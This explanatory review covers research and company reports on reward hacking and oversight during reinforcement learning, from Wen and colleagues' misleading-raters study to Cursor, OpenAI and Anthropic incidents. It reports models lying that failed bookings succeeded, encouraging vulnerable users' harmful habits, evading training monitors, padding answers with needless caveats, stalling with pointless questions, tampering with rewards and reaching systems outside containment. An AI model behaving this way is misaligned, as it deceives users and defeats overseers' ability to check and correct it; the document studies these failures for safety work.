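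The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Collecting more comparisons without these lines would only have made the hand better at blocking the camera.

### Raters with a few minutes per answer

Language models can also learn to produce work that only looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem.

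The researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Those judging programs could run them on their own tests.

The researchers did not train on the raters' verdicts. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had noticed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

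| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings respectively, but barely changed how many were correct. In the first setting, raters did worse than chance when judging the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

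The programming reward checked roughly what a hurried rater would check, and the model learned to pass those checks. Its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first one. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled the same way as the raters.

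### A challenge to the result

These experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. The training setup had more serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs that made reward hacking likely.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model was given fewer than 500 tokens of each. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they did not in 86 to 88 percent of the examples. The reward models were given none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward answers for sounding correct. When the critics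 repeated the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the proxy score no longer rose while accuracy fell. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this last run suggests that the newer model or the reasoning step also made a difference.

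According to the critics, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since human judges often lack the full text too. The critics object that the original paper never mentions the cuts. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two settings, but they found that the programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The 2024 figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does to reviewers. But real people judged the outputs, so the figures do support the narrower claim that training on a reward that cannot check the facts can make wrong answers harder for people to catch. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general incentive to mislead. They say it has already caused problems in production systems that learned from users' feedback, and OpenAI's release of an overly agreeable model in 2025 is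 an example.

### Learning from users' approval

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped lead a study of that incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the latest policy held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

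This is periodic feedback on the current policy's behaviour, which advocates of interactive feedback recommend. The model had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one task the model tried to book a flight or a table for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, and each new round of ratings reinforced the lie.

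Most people would not reward every kind of bad behaviour, so the researchers also tested a mixed population. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2 percent of the simulated users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling. The model learned to identify these users from background information and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

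An outside reviewer could find this fault by reading conversations. A random sample of about 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these users, and the harm was obvious enough that other language models could usually recognise it. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the fault because they did not contain the cues that triggered it. Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much, since the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

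Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini as an automated reviewer to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task, the reviewer stopped the lies about successful bookings and the model learned a subtler form of manipulation that the reviewer was less likely to catch.

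The study had no real users, and the researchers concede that parts of it were unrealistic. Paid raters may also be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater and cannot tailor its behaviour.

### Automated reviewers during training

An automated reviewer can judge every output, which people don't have time to do, but it can still misjudge what it reads. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies how well such reviewers, called monitors in the paper, prevent reward hacking when their verdicts change the reward.

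In their main task, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. A loophole let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own. The model wrote 256 answers per training step for 400 steps, and the researchers ran each version ten times, with the data in a different order each time.

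An answer counted as reward hacking if it passed the model's own replacement test but would have failed the real ones. A run counted as hacking if such answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct answers fell below half their starting rate, which happened when a few runs collapsed into producing useless code. Without a monitor, every run counted as hacking.

The researchers tested two kinds of monitor. A judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, read each answer and scored how suspicious it was. A probe, a small classifier, checked the trained model's internal activity for signs of deception. The researchers did not tell either monitor about the specific loophole. An answer lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it.

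Models still exploited the loophole in most runs. The researchers measured how many problems the trained models could solve with the loophole closed. Models trained against the judge did slightly better than the untrained model, and models trained against the probe did slightly worse. Both solved fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole from the start.

### When hacking pays

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, less 3 if the monitor flags it. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points, plus 3 if it is correct, less 3 if the monitor flags it by mistake. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt is correct, and a the chance that the monitor judges an answer correctly, whether honest or not. Honest attempts then earn more on average when

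a > 1 − p/2.

Honest attempts succeeded about 35 percent of the time when hacking took hold, so the monitor had to be right more than 82.5 percent of the time for honesty to earn more than hacking. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Before training, the real judge caught 67 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of other answers. At those rates, a hack earned 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45, so honesty had no advantage even before the model adapted.

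The formula also suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, since a higher p lowers the accuracy a monitor needs. In the experiments, easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Only 60 percent of unmonitored runs hacked when the untrained model's success rate was 49 percent instead of 20 percent.

But accuracy matters less than whether the mistakes follow a pattern. The researchers simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict and reversing it at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time suppressed hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The 70 percent version is well below the formula's threshold, so average rewards cannot explain its result. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn, whereas a real monitor tends to make the same mistake about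 the same kind of answer. The judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent over three of the runs it supervised.

### Better ways to use a monitor

More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, but a judge's accuracy before training did not predict how much it would lose. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were both right about 85 percent of the time before training, but models trained against GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

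Small penalties did not stop the hacking. With the largest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score for hacking, 40 percent of runs ended in useless answers, because keeping that score low had become more rewarding than solving problems.

Another option is to discard flagged answers, so that the model learns nothing from them. This reduced evasion of the probe but did not help with the judge. Even when the researchers discarded every true hack, as a perfect monitor would, the model still learned to hack in 4 of 10 runs. Failed attempts at the hack, and correct solutions that also replaced the tests, remained in the training data, and nothing taught the model that replacing the tests was wrong.

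Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In the first, the model answered patients' medical questions and received half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. It learned to agree even though correct answers earned twice as much, which supports the concern about rewarding approval. A monitor with a more sensitive threshold, a stronger judge and easier questions cut the rate of wrong agreement by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half credit, and did not reduce performance.

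In the second task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave detail twice its normal weight. The model learned to invent facts. The first judge had no effect, but the improved version reduced hacking by 86 percentage points. It did not fully make up for the faulty reward, however. A fact-checking system could confirm 11 percent of claims without a judge, 32 percent with the improved judge and 49 percent when detail had its normal weight.

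The researchers tested only one small model, and they knew each loophole in advance and could measure it, which designers usually cannot do. They also found that people agreed with an automated judge on 96 percent of 50 medical answers, but that judge supplied the reward in the medical task and was not the monitor. Agreement on a sample of ordinary answers is weak evidence that people would agree with the judge on answers shaped by training to score well with it.

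### Alerts and training signals

A team can use a monitor's verdict as an alert or as a training signal. An alert prompts people to read the suspicious outputs and decide whether to stop the run or repair the objective, without affecting the policy's reward. A training signal changes the reward, which can teach the policy to hide the fault from the monitor.

This is awkward for interactive feedback, which relies on training signals. The risk is smaller if people use an alert to repair the objective rather than to penalise each flagged output. An engineer who read a few of the flagged LeetCode programs would see that the model was replacing the tests, and could run the tests somewhere the model could not change them. The model would then have to solve the problems to earn its reward.

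An alert can be useful even with many false alarms. If 1 percent of answers are hacks and the judge is as accurate as it was before training, about 16 percent of the answers it flags will be real hacks. An engineer would need to read only 17 flagged answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a real hack, compared with about 300 random answers. At ten minutes each, that is less than three hours of reading instead of 50.

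Keeping alerts separate from training takes some care. If a team runs many versions of a policy and keeps the ones that trigger no alerts, it may select policies that the monitor cannot catch. A second judge used only for alerts may not be independent of the first. Wong and colleagues showed outputs from three runs supervised by Qwen3 235B to three other judges that had played no part in the training. These judges' accuracy had also fallen, by 30 to 34 percent.

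Once a policy has trained against a monitor, a drop in alerts could mean either that the fault is gone or that the monitor no longer detects it. Some people therefore have to keep reading outputs that no monitor has flagged.

### Which errors more frequent review can remove

When reviewers miss a fault, more frequent checks may only repeat the mistake, depending on why they missed it. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 faulty outputs and misses the fault in 40 of them. The table compares two possible explanations, assuming that a different person does each further review.

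| Why reviewers miss faults | Missed after one review | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention only | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| 30 faults that no reviewer can see, plus lapses on the rest | 40 | 31 | 30 |

After one review, the two cases look the same. A team can tell them apart by giving two reviewers the same planted faults. In the first case, the second reviewer misses 40 percent of the faults that the first one missed, compared with 79 percent in the second case.

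Wen and colleagues' programming raters shared many of their mistakes. The correlation between a rater's verdict and the true answer was 0.49. If raters had made unrelated mistakes, the correlation between two raters would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), but it was 0.63. Their verdicts also correlated more strongly with the two simplest tests than with the true answer. A second or third rater would therefore have caught fewer of the wrong programs than the error rates alone suggest. The bugs in the training setup matter less here because this comparison is about the raters, not how much training changed the model.

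More frequent review works well for faults that are rare, new, or visible but easily overlooked. A reviewer who reads more conversations is more likely to see one from the 2 percent of vulnerable users. A reviewer who returns later in the run can see behaviour that did not exist at the last check. A second look also often catches what a tired reviewer missed.

It does not remove errors that reviewers share, such as the Atari contractors' preference for hitting the ball over scoring. It also does not reveal what they cannot observe, such as the gap between the robot hand and the object. The remedy is to give reviewers more information or to find reviewers who make different mistakes. The white lines gave reviewers more information about the robot hand, and access to the tool's error messages would do the same for someone judging the booking assistant.

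Sometimes the missing information does not exist yet. A traveller will reward the booking assistant's lie if they rate it straight after the conversation, but not if they rate it after arriving at the airport. For faults like this, a short checking interval helps only if someone also checks the outcome later.

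## Surveys and reports from working systems

Two studies of reward design found that practitioners already revise their objectives. This largely contradicts an assumption behind the case for interactive feedback, that designers set an objective once and check the result only at the end. But the practitioners mostly made these revisions between training runs, and many of the rewards they settled on were still wrong. AI companies have since described correcting rewards during training or soon after a release, with mixed success.

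### How practitioners revise a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning about their most recent reward function, and 92 percent had designed it by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on teaching cars to drive with reinforcement learning. The researchers behind eight of the papers described how they had designed the reward, and all of them had used trial and error.

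This is the loop of training, evaluating and rewriting that Roy described. People's judgements of behaviour change the objective between runs but not during them. The samples are small and cover hand-written rewards, so they don't show how often companies training large language models revise their rewards.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward in a one-hour session. All had experience with reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. The agent was on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

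Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn with the true objective as its reward, but 97 percent of participants added hints about how to do the task, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

Even after this trial and error, 16 of the 30 final rewards did not encode the task. Each of those rewards had at least one grid layout in which its best policy was not the best policy for the true objective. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but when they were in opposite corners, only 14 did.

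One participant gave the agent −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, and +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent earns 0.3 a step there and risks getting thirsty if it goes to the food. The participant had ranked the states from worst to best, but an agent adds up its rewards over time, so a mildly good state that it can stay in may be worth more than a very good one that is hard to reach. In total, 83 percent of participants ranked states like this, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

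Watching the agent didn't reliably reveal such mistakes. Most of the faulty rewards failed when the food and water were in opposite corners, but the software placed them at random for each new agent, and only a third of the possible layouts were of this kind. A participant who tested a reward on one agent therefore had a two in three chance of not seeing such a layout.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

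Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues used standard versions of three algorithms to retest every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm.

The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or an average of 4 more steps per 200-step episode. But some differences were far larger. One participant rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

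The researchers also ranked 5,196 possible rewards by how well agents did on the true objective when trained on each. They then changed one setting, lowering the discount factor (how much the agent values later rewards) from 0.99 to 0.8. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order.

Designers who repair a reward in one run cannot assume that the repair will work in another, especially if they have changed the algorithm. This is one reason to correct a reward during the run, when designers can test the correction on the policy that needs it. They may also have to repeat the work for their next model.

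### What revision between runs costs

Agents in the grid experiments took at most 11 minutes to train, so four attempts took less than 45 minutes. If a run takes two weeks, four full attempts take eight weeks. A team can save time by testing its rewards on shorter runs, but Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than any agent they used for tuning.

If each test run is a tenth as long as the final run, four tests add only 40 percent to the amount of training, but they don't show how the policy behaves after the first tenth. A late fault could still appear in the final run, as one did with the repaired glucose-monitoring reward.

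The driving papers fit this pattern. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in them, probably because trial and error had removed any. But at least 13 of the 19 papers still had subtler errors. They rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, or penalised ones that seemed bad, such as changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one racing game, the cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

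The researchers found worse errors without training anything. For nine of the papers, they calculated the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before a reward would favour staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the two options are equally good when

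score for staying parked = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash.

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −10. A car that crashed on ten trips out of eleven would then have the same average score as one that stayed parked. If trips are 10 kilometres long and designers want at most one crash per million kilometres, a crash has to score about −10 million.

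None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, by Knox and colleagues' estimate. Under the strictest reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still have scored favorably. Eight of the rewards were for autonomous driving, and the other was for a video game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

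Designers may choose a small crash penalty because a beginner crashes so often that a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. The weight that works best in a short test run may therefore be far too low for a competent driver. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers fix the true penalty in advance, start training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. The reward would then change during the run as planned, without reviewers having to discover an error first.

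### An update that pleased its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company missed the problem.

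OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model handled memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

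These invented numbers show how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If one change raises the weight on approval to 0.3, the frank answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. If two such changes raise it to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, a reversal that a team would miss if it tested each change separately.

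OpenAI had several checks in place before release, and they did not agree.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including tests of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

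OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

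More feedback from users would not have prevented this. Their approval was part of both the reward and the evidence that the update was good, so the trial was liable to miss the same errors as the training. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with the boat race in 2016, when it measured racing skill with the same flawed score it used as the agent's reward. The expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but they had not identified it as sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

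OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when they were hard to measure and user trials looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and invite some users to try models earlier. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, so a team that relies on it has to accept a slower feedback loop.

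Some faults develop over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No test score or training measure moved sharply enough to point to a cause. A single mention was harmless, and people noticed the pattern only after it had grown across model generations. OpenAI attributed the pattern to small incentives in training.

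### Learning from users every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, uses a much shorter loop. Its model Composer writes and edits code at a user's request, and can read files and run commands to do so. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on the behaviour of people using it for real work. Each cycle has five steps.

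1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor converts these interactions, which amount to billions of tokens, into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues want it short so that the model learns from responses to its current, or nearly current, behaviour. They say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation, which agrees with the experiments on fresh labels for language models. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data, and only a product with many users could collect it this quickly.

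In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often. Latency was also 10.3 percent lower. These are the vendor's own figures, reported without baseline rates or margins of error. Training on user behaviour appears to have helped, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the benefit came from training every five hours instead of, say, every week.

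Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls (instructions to read a file or run a command). Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so the model never received a bad reward for one. Training did make honest attempts less likely when they failed, so broken calls became more common on tasks where the model usually failed. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company first noticed them.

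In the second case, Composer learned to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written, so it could safely put off a risky edit by asking a question. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Engineers monitoring the model saw the problem and changed the reward function, which stabilised the share of responses that contained edits. Jackson and colleagues say that share would otherwise have fallen steeply.

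Cursor uses its users' behaviour to update the model every five hours, but this feedback could not repair the rules that turned the behaviour into a reward. In both cases engineers had to find the mistake and rewrite the rule. The company doesn't report how long this took, so the time between corrections to the objective may be much longer than five hours.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true, but designers still need to find out whether the reward does capture what users want. Users can complain about a model that keeps asking questions, but they may keep an edit with a security flaw they haven't noticed. Because users work with the model while it trains, they are also exposed to any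 fault that the pre-release tests miss.

### A shorter loop for smaller decisions

Cursor had used the same approach earlier on Tab, a model that suggests the next change to a programmer's code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The time is shorter partly because accepting or rejecting a suggestion is a small decision that a programmer can make immediately, whereas Composer may wait up to an hour to learn how a user responded to an edit.

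They illustrate Tab's reward with a simplified version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that it will be accepted is above 25 percent. The real reward was more complicated and also accounted for the suggestion's size.

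The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had been accepting 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the main benefit would be 21 fewer unwanted suggestions. This is an improvement if the aim is to avoid distracting people, but acceptance doesn't establish that the code was correct.

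A short loop can still expose many people to a mistake. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in an hour and a half. If a faulty version reached every user, a fault affecting 1 in 10,000 requests would occur about 2,500 times before the next update.

Longer tasks will make the loop slower. Jackson and colleagues expect future versions of Composer to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They hope the feedback will be clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. But the model will then do more of its work between human judgements.

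### Finding reward errors during a large run

In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two faults. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its answers and code comments, even in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats and disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

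Anthropic returned to a version of the model saved before it had learned these habits, changed the training environments where it had picked them up, and resumed the run. An environment is a simulated task together with its reward rules. This is a clear example of people judging a policy during training and changing its objective before release. Going back to the saved version may have mattered as much as changing the reward. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, switching to a better reward model often did not repair a policy that had already trained on a worse one.

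Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards. It then built tools to monitor what its models learned, and gradually expanded them into an automated review of every training environment before and during a training run.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than this review could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one the automated review flagged. Faults accumulated faster than the company could fix them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is about how fast a system changes between checks, but here the objective was also growing faster than people could check it.

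In April, Anthropic responded by stopping all changes to its training environments for about a month. It also rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new check. During this time it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Their problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings.

The new process still depended on people's judgement. In some cases the automated review correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in training too long. Anthropic has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Controlled tests of automated monitors have mostly examined what the monitors miss, rather than correct warnings that people dismiss.

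Some errors were in the software that calculated the rewards. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise its models for their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, because doing so could teach them to hide it. But a software mistake exposed some of that reasoning to the reward function. For Mythos, it exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The mistake also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. People who read only the models' answers would have been unlikely to find it.

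To test what uncorrected environments can do, Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model was more willing to take harmful actions to complete a task, and even to tamper with its own reward, than the same model before this training or several of the company's public models. The experiment shows that exploitable rewards can do lasting damage to a model's behaviour. But it doesn't measure how much damage Anthropic's reviews had prevented, because the company chose only faulty environments, whereas an ordinary run would mix them with sound ones.

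### Pausing to contain a model

In July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. These were partly containment failures, in which a model can reach systems its developers meant to block. Reward errors need a separate fix, because better containment limits what a model can damage without changing its objective, and improving the reward doesn't close gaps in containment.

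The two kinds of fault can occur together. Anthropic blamed its incidents on both security weaknesses and its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to this willingness but did not think they were the only cause.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. During the pause it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also said it was improving its reward models and applying its methods for preventing reward hacking at more stages of training, which are the only measures listed here that change what a model learns to do.

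The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's August document leaves the pause to staff, although Fortune (2026) later described it as automatic.

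This gives people about an hour to stop a run, far less than the three days of training that Anthropic had to discard in February. But the hour starts only when the monitoring detects something, so the run continues if a fault in the reward produces behaviour that looks normal. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing as the model use it monitors.

The system also relies partly on what models write in their reasoning. Fortune (2026) noted that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their motives.

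*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI published the account on 1 September.

Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a training environment, and modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved version of the classifier.

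These pauses show that large companies can stop and restart training when they have a strong enough reason. But these companies paused because of what models had done outside their test environments. It is harder to tell whether a company would stop an expensive run over a subtler fault, such as slightly too agreeable answers, since OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

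### Errors that nobody reports

Companies can report only the errors they find. Anthropic's figure of more than 10 percent covers the environments it flagged, and the true share of faulty ones could be higher. A company with poor monitoring might report fewer problems than one with good monitoring, even if its training was worse. Companies also decide which incidents to publish, and they have commercial reasons to choose ones they handled well.

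A company could estimate how many faults it is missing by asking two teams to review the same environments separately. Suppose one team finds 100 faults and the other finds 80, including 60 that the first team also found. The second team caught 60 percent of the first team's faults. If it catches all faults at that rate, its 80 are 60 percent of a total of about 133. Together the teams found 120, which leaves about 13 that neither noticed. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

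None of these reports includes a second run without the correction. In such a run, Mythos Preview might have kept its odd habits until release, or later training might have removed them. Researchers in the controlled comparisons of feedback schedules could train the same starting model several ways, but doing this with a company's largest model is expensive. When a company goes back to a saved version, as Anthropic did, it could run a cheaper test by training an isolated copy on the old rewards for a few more days and comparing it with the corrected run.
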